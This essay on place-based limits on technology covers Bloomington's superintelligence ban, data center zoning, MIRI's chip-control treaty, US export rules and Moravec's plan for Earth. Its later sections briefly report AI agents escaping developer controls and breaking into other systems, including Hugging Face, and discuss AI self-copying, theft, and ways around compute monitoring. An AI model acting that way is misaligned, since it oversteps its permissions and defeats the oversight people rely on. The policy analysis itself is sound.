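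Supporters argue that it makes little sense to ban a plant because of how it was bred when an identical one could have grown by chance. The EU's food safety authority found that category 1 plants are no riskier than conventional ones, iDNES.cz reports, and Czech farming groups hope for crops that cope better with drought and disease. Klára Hrdá, who founded a Czech seed initiative, disputes that the plants are equivalent and thinks shoppers should know what they are buying. IFOAM Organics Europe, which represents organic farming, is more worried that companies will use patents to control the seeds. The safety finding does not resolve either objection, since a person can consider a food safe and still want to choose how farmers and companies produce it.

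### When the technology became small and useful

Compliance with Green Bank's radio rules declined even though its technicians could find almost any transmitter. They could not give each household a reason to switch off its router. A family that did so would lose the internet that evening, while the telescope would hardly benefit because hundreds of other routers were still running nearby. Obeying the rule achieved less as more people ignored it. A serious fine might have changed this, but officials would have had to impose it on the observatory's neighbors for doing something that is normal everywhere else in the country.

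In Europe the ban on growing modified crops has been easier to maintain because MON 810 offered most farmers little and shoppers nothing they could notice. Modified soy, by contrast, made meat and milk cheaper to produce, and governments let it in even though its labels made it easy to identify. Gene editing is the only one of these cases in which detection failed, and lawmakers responded by redefining what counted as a leak. A town would find it similarly hard to detect an AI service that people reach through an ordinary internet connection. A large cluster of the chips that run such services would be easier to find because it needs a building and a heavy power supply.

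The burden also falls on different people. Astronomers everywhere benefit from the quiet in West Virginia, but the people who can't phone for an ambulance live inside the zone, so the pressure to loosen the rules comes from local governments. European voters who dislike modified crops get the ban they want, while imported feed keeps the price of their food down. Much of the burden falls on the few farmers who would like to plant the crops, and they have far fewer votes than the ban's supporters.

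Some leaks are also easier to undo than others. A router stops interfering as soon as somebody unplugs it, but a modified seed can grow and shed pollen the following year. Corn seldom survives a northern European winter, so it is fairly easy to keep separate. Oilseed rape is much harder, because its tiny seeds spill at harvest and can sprout in the same field years later, after the farmer has switched to an unmodified variety.

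## American towns that ban data centers and superintelligence

During 2026 several American cities banned or paused data centers, or tried to. Bloomington, Indiana, voted to ban superintelligence, which nobody had yet announced building. A city council usually gets some warning of a data center, because the developer has to find land, satisfy the zoning code and arrange a very large supply of electricity, and the council can often refuse. A resident can open an AI model in a browser without asking anyone, so the council gets no such warning.

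### The Bloomington ordinance

Indiana University, which encourages its students and faculty to use ChatGPT, has its main campus in Bloomington. Dave Rollo, a city council member, first asked the council to act on AI in 2023, when he proposed a resolution calling for a moratorium on developing general AI until someone could guarantee that it would serve human values. He withdrew it after an hour of discussion, once the university had given its views, according to B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*.

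He tried again in June 2026, and this time the council agreed 9–0, as City of Bloomington's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows. The preamble cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 25% chance that AI leads to a catastrophe. On the same day the council voted 5–4 to make the seasonal closure of Kirkwood Avenue permanent, B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington council votes 5–4 to codify permanent seasonal Kirkwood closure* reports. The AI resolution may have passed so easily because it asked nobody in Bloomington to change anything, whereas closing a street affects shops and drivers right away.

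Ordinance 2026-29 was meant to be legally binding. All seven members present voted for it on November 4. RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026), a hostile column on a conservative site, reproduces the main clause from a post by Peter Jensen, who campaigns for such bans. The clause forbids any person or corporation to distribute superintelligence, permit its distribution, or deploy it on the premises of any resident or business, whatever the purpose, but it doesn't mention building one. A company would break the rule by supplying the service to a laptop in Bloomington, even if its servers were in another state.

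The ban defines superintelligence as a system that vastly outperforms any human on measures of intelligence and improves itself autonomously. Rollo told Indiana Public Media that AI already does a growing share of the work of training AI and will probably soon do essentially all of it, which is the threshold he wants to avoid crossing. But he conceded that the ban was unenforceable for now, because experts disagree about where the threshold lies.

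The city could fine a continuing violation up to $2,500 a day, or about $912,500 a year. It could also refer cases to the county prosecutor, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). Rollo told his colleagues in a memo that enforcement would cost the city nothing, because the ordinance left it entirely to the city's discretion.

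Press accounts conflict on how the ban could end. Indiana Public Media reported that the council had amended the draft to remove both possible fines for users and a rule that 95% of eligible voters would have to agree to a repeal. RedState described a version that could still be repealed only if scientists agreed, with 99.9999% certainty, that the technology was safe, and more than 95% of registered voters then voted yes. Indiana Public Media is probably right about the vote, since it interviewed Rollo about the changes and RedState's columnist may have read an earlier draft.

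Either test would have been nearly impossible to pass. A certainty of 99.9999% leaves a risk of one in a million, so Amodei's 25% estimate would have to fall by a factor of 250,000. In a town with 50,000 registered voters, 2,500 people could block a repeal by staying home. The vote might also have been unlawful, since RedState points out that an Indiana city can hold an election only where the legislature has expressly authorized it. American courts also generally don't let one council stop a later council from repealing an ordinary law. More realistically, the ban could expire once Indiana passed a suitable law of its own. WBIW describes the ordinance as a temporary measure to fill the gap left by the state and federal governments.

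Mayor Kerry Thomson announced her veto on November 19. She told Indiana Public Media that passing a law "carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle," and that Rollo was open to revising the ordinance. An override takes six of the council's nine votes, so the seven members who passed the ordinance could override her if at least six of them voted to.

### Recognizing a superintelligence

Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University who also works on cybersecurity, said he admired Rollo but called the ordinance "pointless." He compared it to a law that bans drugs that are "too strong" without defining how strong that is or how anyone would know. He thinks AI already meets some definitions of superintelligence.

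Both parts of the definition invite this objection. An AI could outdo every living mathematician and still do badly on other "measures of intelligence", so the ordinance would need to settle how many tests a system must win and by how much. Self-improvement is just as hard to define. A company's models might write the training code, choose the data and check the results while an engineer approves each run. If the company said that the engineer was in charge, Rollo could reply that the engineer was a formality.

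Cate's comparison also suggests a remedy. Drug laws work because they name the substances and laboratories can test for them. A city doesn't have to write the list or run the tests itself. If a national agency tested AI models and published which ones counted as superintelligent, Bloomington could ban the listed models in a single sentence.

A bill in Congress would create such an agency. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, two months before the Bloomington vote. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the agency would review models, watch them for dangerous capabilities throughout their use, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill's penalties are much heavier than Bloomington's. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, and a court could force a company to dissolve.

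The bill also sets a much lower threshold than the city does. It covers a system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, and Cate could reasonably argue that existing systems meet that description. The vagueness would matter less under the bill than in Bloomington, where the police have no experts to ask, because an agency with its own experts could issue detailed rules and companies could ask it for a decision in advance.

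Until such an agency exists, the city's best evidence would probably come from the company. A firm that thought it had built a superintelligence might well advertise it, and an employee might report a firm that kept quiet. Otherwise, as RedState's columnist pointed out, an officer who saw the app open on an office computer could not tell whether the software behind it was illegal.

### Watching the users

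A ban on using AI is harder to enforce than a ban on distributing it. Suppose a Bloomington accountant opens a forbidden model on her laptop. Her internet provider can see that she contacted an AI company's servers, but encryption hides her question and the answer. If the company runs an ordinary chatbot on the same servers, the provider can't tell which one she is using. To catch her, the city would need to see her screen, search her laptop or get her account records.

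Thomson objected to this kind of monitoring of private digital activity, and the timing made it especially awkward. Three weeks before the superintelligence vote, the council had unanimously banned automated license plate readers and third-party surveillance cameras, according to Indiana Public Media's *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026). Residents had protested that the federal government might use the cameras for immigration enforcement. Since the city won't record license plates on public streets, it is unlikely to want to record which software people use at home.

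Rollo answers that the ordinance was always aimed at developers and the companies that deploy their systems. "We're not going after the users," he said. This is a better answer than the mayor's statement suggests, because a ban on suppliers can require them to do the checking. Online betting companies already have to confirm where a customer is before taking a bet, since some states allow online betting and others don't. An AI company could likewise refuse service to anyone inside the Bloomington city limits, so the police wouldn't need to inspect anyone's laptop. But the company would have to track its customers' locations, and an accountant determined to use the model could route her connection through a computer in Chicago or drive out of the city.

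The arrangement also depends on there being a company to hold responsible. If the developer publishes a model for anyone to download, or somebody steals a copy, people can run it on their own hardware. The city could fine whoever put the model online if it could find them and an Indiana court had jurisdiction over them. After that, the city could learn who had a copy only by searching computers.

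### Banning the buildings

Data centers don't have these problems, because anybody can see one. Towns usually restrict them through zoning, the local law that sets what people may build on each piece of land. A city can leave data centers off the list of permitted uses, or pause new applications with a moratorium while it writes rules.

A 2025 amendment allowed data centers in the light manufacturing district of Urbana, Ohio, clearing the way for one south of the city. After months of opposition and standing-room-only meetings, the city council unanimously restored the old code, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council reverses data center zoning change*. The planning commission had already backed the reversal 7–0.

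The Indianapolis council voted 23–1 to pause new data center projects through the end of 2027, according to WIBC's *Data Center Moratorium Moves Forward After Indy Council Vote*, although a development commission still had to approve the plan. Three data centers approved earlier in the year could go ahead. Council President Maggie Lewis wanted time to study the effects on water and electricity. Michael-Paul Hart, who cast the only vote against, wanted clear building standards instead and predicted that developers would spend the pause drawing up plans for when it ended.

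In Minneapolis, the city council failed to pass an outright ban, then voted 7–6 for a compromise that would have allowed data centers only in two downtown districts, with the council deciding on each one. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. He called the rules confusing and argued that data centers would help pay the city's bills while property taxes were rising, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes City Council's police chief rejection*. FOX 9's *Minneapolis City Council fails to overturn mayor vetoes on police chief nomination* quotes him describing the result as "a de facto ban". On November 20, supporters got seven of the nine votes they needed to override the veto. The city's moratorium was due to end the next day, and council members were still looking for a replacement that afternoon, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override Mayor Frey's vetoes*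 (2026).

| City | Council vote | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urbana, Ohio | Unanimous | No data centers in the light manufacturing district | Adopted |
| Indianapolis, Indiana | 23–1 | No new projects through 2027 | Sent to the development commission |
| Minneapolis, Minnesota | 7–6 | Two downtown districts only, with council approval for each project | Mayor's veto; override failed 7–5 |

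A city can also accept data centers and regulate their effects on neighbors. The *Aurora Responsible Data Center Ordinance* (2026), from the City of Aurora, Illinois, defines measures of noise, water and power that an inspector can check. Power usage effectiveness is the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. At a value of 1.5, every 100 megawatts of computing needs another 50 for cooling and other equipment. Water usage effectiveness is the water used per unit of computing energy. At one liter per kilowatt-hour, 100 megawatts of computers running all day would use 2.4 million liters.

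These ratios measure efficiency, so a data center can score well and still draw a lot of power. One with 100 megawatts of computers and a ratio of 1.2 draws 120 megawatts, while one with 20 megawatts of computers and a worse ratio of 1.5 draws only 30. Residents worried about the local grid would be better off with the less efficient one, so a city concerned about total power use has to limit it directly.

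### A town without data centers still has AI

None of these measures makes AI harder to use. If Urbana's nearest data center is 500 miles away, a signal takes about eight thousandths of a second to travel there and back through optical fiber. A chatbot usually takes far longer to write its first word. Nobody in Urbana would notice the delay, and students, employers and police officers there could use the same services as before.

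The town avoids the building itself, along with its noise, water use and land use, which matters a good deal to the people who would have lived next door. But this protection can be incomplete, because towns share power grids and sometimes water supplies. If the developer moves to the next county and buys electricity from the same utility, Urbana's residents may help pay for new power lines through their bills while the other county collects the property tax.

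A ban on data centers is easy to enforce but doesn't change the effects of AI on jobs, schools and private life. Bloomington's ban on superintelligence is aimed at those effects and at much worse ones, but the city can't tell when anyone has broken it. Like a data center ban, the 2015 European law on genetically modified crops left a gap, since governments could keep the plants out of their fields but not out of their cattle feed.

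Even a town ban on superintelligence that worked perfectly would have limited effect. It could stop a Bloomington employer from replacing its staff with a superintelligence, at least until a competitor in Indianapolis did so and took its customers. It could not reduce the existential risk that Rollo cares about most, because that risk comes from superintelligence existing at all.

### What a city has the power to forbid

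American cities get their powers from their states. Under *home rule*, a state lets its cities govern local matters without asking the legislature each time. Rollo argued that Bloomington could set its own rules because neither Indiana nor the federal government had a law on superintelligence. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because Indiana's Home Rule Act explicitly withholds some powers. Besides the limit on elections, it bars cities from writing the law that governs lawsuits between private persons. Rollo hoped that the ordinance would help individuals sue AI companies and win court orders to stop them. The city could not create a new right to sue, but the ordinance might have helped a little, since judges sometimes treat the breach of a safety ordinance as evidence of negligence.

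A state can also pre-empt its cities' rules. Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* counts 12 proposed bills that could do this. Five of them, in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, would create a "right to compute", and most of these follow a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state lawmakers. Under these five bills, a local government would have to meet a very high legal standard to restrict AI, whether through bans, fees, permit conditions or tests. Montana enacted a right to compute in 2025. If Ohio did the same, a developer might use it to challenge a zoning code like Urbana's, though a city that could point to noise or a water shortage would have a much better defense than one that simply disliked AI.

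Indianapolis has already passed a local law in the hope of changing a state one. In 2023 its council voted 18–5 to ban semiautomatic assault weapons and raise the age for buying a gun to 21, knowing that a 2011 state law prevented the city from regulating guns. According to Indianapolis Business Journal's *City-County Council approves proposals targeting gun violence*, the ordinance would take effect only if the legislature repealed that law. The legislature had loosened gun rules the year before, and a Republican councilor objected to the ordinance's "toothless language". Bloomington is in a better position because Indiana has not taken a side on superintelligence, but an ordinance that annoys state lawmakers could lead them to side against the city.

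Federal pre-emption has been a threat since 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a legislative proposal to override them. An executive order can't repeal a city ordinance, and under this one the proposal was not to override state laws on data center infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. The order therefore threatened rules about AI models much more than rules about data centers.

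Two constitutional problems would remain even if no legislature intervened. One is that states and cities may not unduly burden trade between states. Judges are hardest on rules that favor local businesses, which Bloomington's does not. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although most of the farms were in other states. But courts may still weigh the burden on trade against the local benefit, and the city's lawyers would have the hard task of explaining how keeping a superintelligence out of one college town protects its residents from a danger that could reach them from anywhere.

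The other problem, which a zoning rule about noise hardly raises, is free speech. Courts have yet to settle how far the First Amendment protects what AI systems write, but it does protect the people who use them to write. *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a proposed amendment to Minnesota's constitution that would deny such rights to AI. Critics replied that it could also restrict people who use AI tools to produce their own speech. Bloomington's ban covers every purpose, so it would apply to a resident who wanted help with a letter attacking the city council. The city could argue that the ban targets a dangerous machine rather than anyone's opinions.

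### Pressure on companies and lawmakers

A data center ban gives a town bargaining power because the town can withhold land the company wants. Lewis hoped to use Indianapolis's pause to work out safeguards, and a developer who expects to build there in 2028 has a reason to help. How much the city can get depends on the company's other options. If ten towns would suit the company equally well and all are willing, none can ask for much, but if nine refuse, the tenth can demand better noise walls and more tax revenue. Widespread local bans would therefore make data centers more expensive and improve the terms for places that still accept them. They would slow the growth of AI only if acceptable sites became scarce nationwide, and even then companies could look abroad.

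Rollo, who never expected to win by bargaining, said that fining OpenAI $2,500 a day would not matter and asked people to picture "a quilt work of hundreds of cities" with the same law. Maximum daily fines from 300 cities would total about $274 million a year, which a large AI company could probably afford. The local laws are meant to pressure legislators, who might prefer one national rule to 300 local ones.

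This has some chance of working, since companies that dislike inconsistent local rules often ask for a national law. But they usually ask for a weak one, and the right-to-compute bills would replace the local rules with very little. Congress also didn't need Bloomington to raise the subject. Sanders's office justified his bill by pointing to AI systems that had escaped their developers' controls and broken into other organizations' computers. The bill also directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence from being developed abroad, which cities could not do even together.

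The strength of the signal depends on what a city gives up to send it. Urbana turned away a data center that somebody wanted to build, and the Minneapolis council split almost evenly when tax revenue was at stake. Bloomington, by contrast, gave up a product that nobody was selling. Its vote drew national attention and a good deal of mockery, and Cate said everyone he sent the news to had laughed out loud. Ridicule may make the next city more reluctant, particularly now that a mayor who says she takes the risks seriously has vetoed the first ordinance.

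Cate thinks AI needs regulation and suggested that Bloomington start with things it controls. He asked whether the city had a privacy ombudsman, strict policies for road cameras, and rules for police and purchasing staff who buy digital technology. Toffler had also wanted an ombudsman, but for technology in general. Rules like the ones Cate asked about would amount to selective adoption by a city government, which could decide that AI may schedule road repairs but not choose which houses the police visit. Officials can enforce that rule by reading their own contracts.

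Bloomington recently got rid of 11 license plate readers by choosing not to renew the contract for them. The city did not have to search any homes or define intelligence to do so. The university police and the state police still use plate readers, because the city does not control what they buy.

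## Keeping advanced AI chips inside declared sites

Bloomington tried to keep superintelligence out of one town. The reverse approach is to keep the computers that could produce it in buildings inspectors know about, and to leave everyone else alone. The Bloomington accountant could then use her laptop unmonitored, because no laptop would be powerful enough to produce superintelligence.

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky cofounded. No government has adopted the plan. The United States has tried for years to control where AI chips go, but its aim is to stay ahead of China, not to create low-tech zones. Its record is still the best evidence on whether chips can be kept within a boundary.

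### Why chips are the usual point of control

An AI developer needs ideas, data and computing power. Ideas and data can cross a border in an email, but large-scale computing takes specialized chips, which somebody has to make, ship and install. The amount of computing also matters a great deal to how well a model performs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites a correlation of more than 95% between the computing used to create a model and its scores on standard tests.

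Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty. Each ASML machine weighs 200 tons, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The supplement estimates that copying the whole supply chain, which China has already started to do, would probably take more than a decade.

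Large sites are also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip in 2025, draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can see the transmission lines that carry that much power. A government could put the chips inside a mountain and run them on diesel, but by the supplement's calculation, 10,000 advanced chips would need about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 would need 20.

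Small clusters are another matter. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

### What the draft treaty requires

The treaty counts computing power in H100-equivalents. Governments would have to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster is a group of chips that share a building, work on the same task or communicate over a very fast connection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the limits are designed to leave most household and personal use unaffected.

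Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, because somebody might repair it.

Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners. People with smaller clusters might have to move them into bigger facilities and use them remotely, as companies already do when they rent computing power. Countries could not spread their chips across more buildings than inspectors can monitor.

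An international technical body would coordinate the inspections, under a council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Inspectors could work at the sites full time, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work that operators reported. If the council ordered a surprise inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council's vote would have to be unanimous, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would go on using satellites and spies to check on each other.

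The chips could keep running existing AI models. Running a model requires much less communication between chips than training one does, so inspectors might insist on cables that are fast enough to run models but too slow for practical training.

The treaty would limit how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, can be used to train a new model. Anyone could use up to 10²² FLOP without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the training in writing. More than 10²⁴ would be forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. This upper limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many FLOP.

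In practice, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a cluster of *n* chips would reach the ceiling in about 10⁹/*n* seconds. The table compares that time with how long Scher and colleagues expect governments to take to find the clusters.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When governments would have found all such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
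| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The schedule allows two years for the smallest clusters, although the treaty's text sets a 120-day deadline for all clusters. Mid-sized clusters look most dangerous, because 16 chips are too slow to be much use to a cheat and 10,000 are too conspicuous. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easy it would be to find 1,000 chips, and think that finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. A hidden cluster of a few hundred could pass the ceiling in a month or two.

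### Countries that refuse

A country that stayed outside the treaty could not buy AI chips, or the machines for making them, from members. If it tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, then sabotage its computers, and as a last resort bomb the facilities. Other members would promise not to retaliate for a justified attack. In a reply to critics, MIRI also proposes rewards for joining, such as use of the coalition's computers and help with the cost of monitoring.

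A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters. The council could amend the treaty without a vote of the other members, so a member such as Brazil would have no say when the United States and China changed the rules.

The treaty is therefore only partly a restriction by place. It confines large clusters to declared sites, but it bans building superintelligence anywhere, which amounts to relinquishment. A low-tech village could never protect itself from the harm that would come from superintelligence existing anywhere. The treaty would give it that protection, but only as long as two distant governments stayed in agreement.

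The draft also assumes that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Rollo told Indiana Public Media that models increasingly do that research themselves. If they can do much of it, inspectors would have to check what each model was working on, as well as whether the chips were training a new one. The draft concedes that this would be harder and might become impossible.

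### Sabotage in place of a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that major powers would keep to a voluntary halt. Armies want abilities that it would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They argue that rivals will restrain one another anyway, in a standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others or might escape its control, a rival would disable the project. The rival could begin with spying and quiet tampering, move on to overt cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and finally fire missiles at the data center.

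MIRI's plan also allows air strikes as a last resort, so the two are closer than they first appear. The main difference is that under the treaty, a country would normally have inspectors' reports and a procedure for disputes before it attacked. In the standoff, each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far, and it might be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections too, partly so that nobody bombs a data center that is only running chatbots. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on AI governance objects that sabotage could lead to war, and that countries might still build dangerous systems for economic reasons, without seeking an advantage over anyone.

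Under the standoff, a country could put its chips anywhere as long as its rivals stayed calm. Hendrycks and colleagues do recommend remote sites, so that an attack would not endanger a city, but this would leave some rural residents living beside a military target. The draft treaty deliberately makes no such recommendation, partly because many data centers already stand near cities.

*Superintelligence Strategy* separately proposes keeping advanced AI chips from terrorists and small hostile states, who may not be deterred by threats. Sellers would need a license naming the buyer of each chip, and officials would visit buyers to check that they still had the chips. The chips could also help confirm their location. A computer at a known place would send a chip a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second would prove that the chip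 was no more than 150 kilometers away. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it seem closer. Several such computers could establish which country the chip was in, and the chip could shut down if it was in the wrong one.

This would work better on new chips than on old ones. Scher and colleagues point out that owners of existing chips could decline the software update, and that a capable government could probably break the security.

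### American rules on who may have the chips

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three tiers. No government has come closer to sorting the whole world by permitted computing power. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, remained largely shut out. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that the rule also covered the weights of closed AI models, the numbers that training produces and the developer keeps private. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, buyers who accepted certain security conditions would have had access to the large clusters needed for training.

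Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and allies, announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the resulting confusion about which parts still applied. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report on whether Chinese AI companies had used the gap to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year after the announcement, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, issued guidance that Chinese-owned companies anywhere had needed licenses all along.

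In November 2026, the government formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule and closed another gap, which had let Chinese companies rent time in third countries on restricted chips they couldn't import. Under the new rule, suppliers need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center anywhere will provide a large amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses now, because someone might divert them.

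This rule applies by company, much as an Amish church's rules apply to members and not to their neighbors. A data center may rent a thousand chips to a Malaysian firm but would need permission to rent them to a Chinese firm. Chips already installed can fall under the rule if the data center changes its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Enforcement depends on data centers finding out who ultimately owns each customer. If a data center won't say, the supplier is presumed to know that the use is forbidden, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

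None of these rules is an attempt at coexistence. No country in the lower tiers had asked for less computing power, and BIS (2026) says the United States wants the rest of the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. In January 2026 the US government loosened its policy on direct sales to China. Baker McKenzie reports that it began reviewing applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. That change fits a government balancing export sales against military risk better than one trying to prevent superintelligence.

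The threshold reflects the same difference in purpose. A Chinese company could rent just under 750 H100s without triggering the new rule and exceed MIRI's training limit in a little over two weeks.

The rule may not survive in court, either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to give it that authority, apparently because it thought existing law did not.

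### What the smuggling figures show

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. They don't explain how they reached this estimate, and the tenfold range suggests nobody has a good count. At about $30,000 a chip, the chips would be worth between $3 billion and $30 billion. One percent of the lower estimate is 1,000 chips, which could pass the treaty's ceiling in 12 days.

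The Tom's Hardware article *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips recently turned up in a data center used by China Telecom. Finished chips may be harder to track than the factories that make them, because they are small and valuable and can change hands several times after the first sale.

The figures are weaker evidence against MIRI's treaty than against export controls. The United States has been trying to keep chips out of China, which wants them, with little help from Chinese authorities. Under the treaty, Chinese officials would be looking for the same chips and could question the technicians who installed them. Other countries are also starting to collect useful records. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require data centers to disclose their chip imports and power use. But if the Chinese government wanted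 to cheat, it would already have a supply of chips that appear in no official sales record, and American officials would know that.

### Getting around the boundary

People can use AI services far from the chips that run them. MIRI wants people to keep using existing chatbots, so a village that dislikes AI, or a town that has banned data centers, would still have to keep those services out itself. A developer might also use networks to get around the limit on training, by spreading one training run across many small clusters in different places, each below the size that owners have to declare. The treaty counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, and it bans research on ways to train models like this outside monitored sites. But inspectors would first have to notice that a few computers in one city were working with a few in another.

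More efficient algorithms are a bigger problem, because they reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing required to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² in about 4.2 years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in a week without being declared or inspected. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, a single invention, the transformer design behind modern chatbots, accounted for about two years' worth of improvement.

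The technical body could keep lowering its limits, but they would eventually cover ordinary computers, so the treaty also restricts research on better algorithms and chips. Even a ban that slowed improvement from a factor of 3 each year to 1.5 might not be enough, because the hundredfold drop would take about 11 years instead of four. To make the limits last 20 years, the ban would have to hold improvement to about 26% a year, and MIRI thinks the halt might need to last for decades.

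Restricting AI research would break the promise to leave everyone else alone, since a mathematician who had never owned an AI chip could violate the law by publishing a better training method. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, but around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

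Software can also act far from the building that houses it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a capable AI could copy itself to other data centers and steal money to pay for its expansion. In July 2026, according to the independent evaluator METR, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Counting chips would not prevent such a breach, because it doesn't require moving any chips.

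Inspectors could limit how much data leaves a site. The weights of a large model might fill a terabyte, which would take about three months to send at one megabit per second, while written answers would still get through easily. The limit would make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere or for a thief to steal it. It would do much less to stop a model from attacking a distant computer, since the commands may be no longer than an ordinary answer. Cutting the connection entirely would stop such attacks, but then nobody outside could use the system, which was Chalmers's objection to a perfectly sealed box. Moving the machines off Earth, as some writers propose, would not prevent these attacks if the machines kept a radio link to Earth.

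## Proposals to reserve Earth, or parts of it, for ordinary humans

In the early 1990s Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested that ordinary humans keep the Earth and that anything much more powerful live in space. Other writers have since imagined dividing up the planet. MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, but most of these plans assume it already exists and would give people who don't want to merge or compete with it a place to live. Toffler's enclaves also depended on stronger neighbors, but those neighbors were human taxpayers who might one day want to move in.

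### Moravec's retirement planet

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots to reason as well as people by about 2040 and to take over nearly all paid work. Companies without employees would still need customers, so he proposed taxing the companies and paying everyone a pension. Governments would lower the retirement age in steps until everyone was retired from birth. He called this the "long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race."

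People would keep control through the vote, which robots would not have. Voters would set taxes and laws, and engineers would build the laws into the software that ran each company. Moravec thought a company built this way would have no desire to cheat, though it might interpret its instructions creatively until programmers adjusted them. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue one, by refusing to deal with it or even by force. Other clauses would split up any company that grew too large. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec added that poorer countries might need international rules to make robot companies pay taxes to the local population.

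Moravec's Earth would have room for low-tech zones, since he expected people to scatter into small "tribes", some of which would live in a comfortable imitation of an earlier period. Individuals could improve their health, looks and intelligence within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further, for instance by moving into a robot body, would have to give up their pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a home in space, and complete freedom there.

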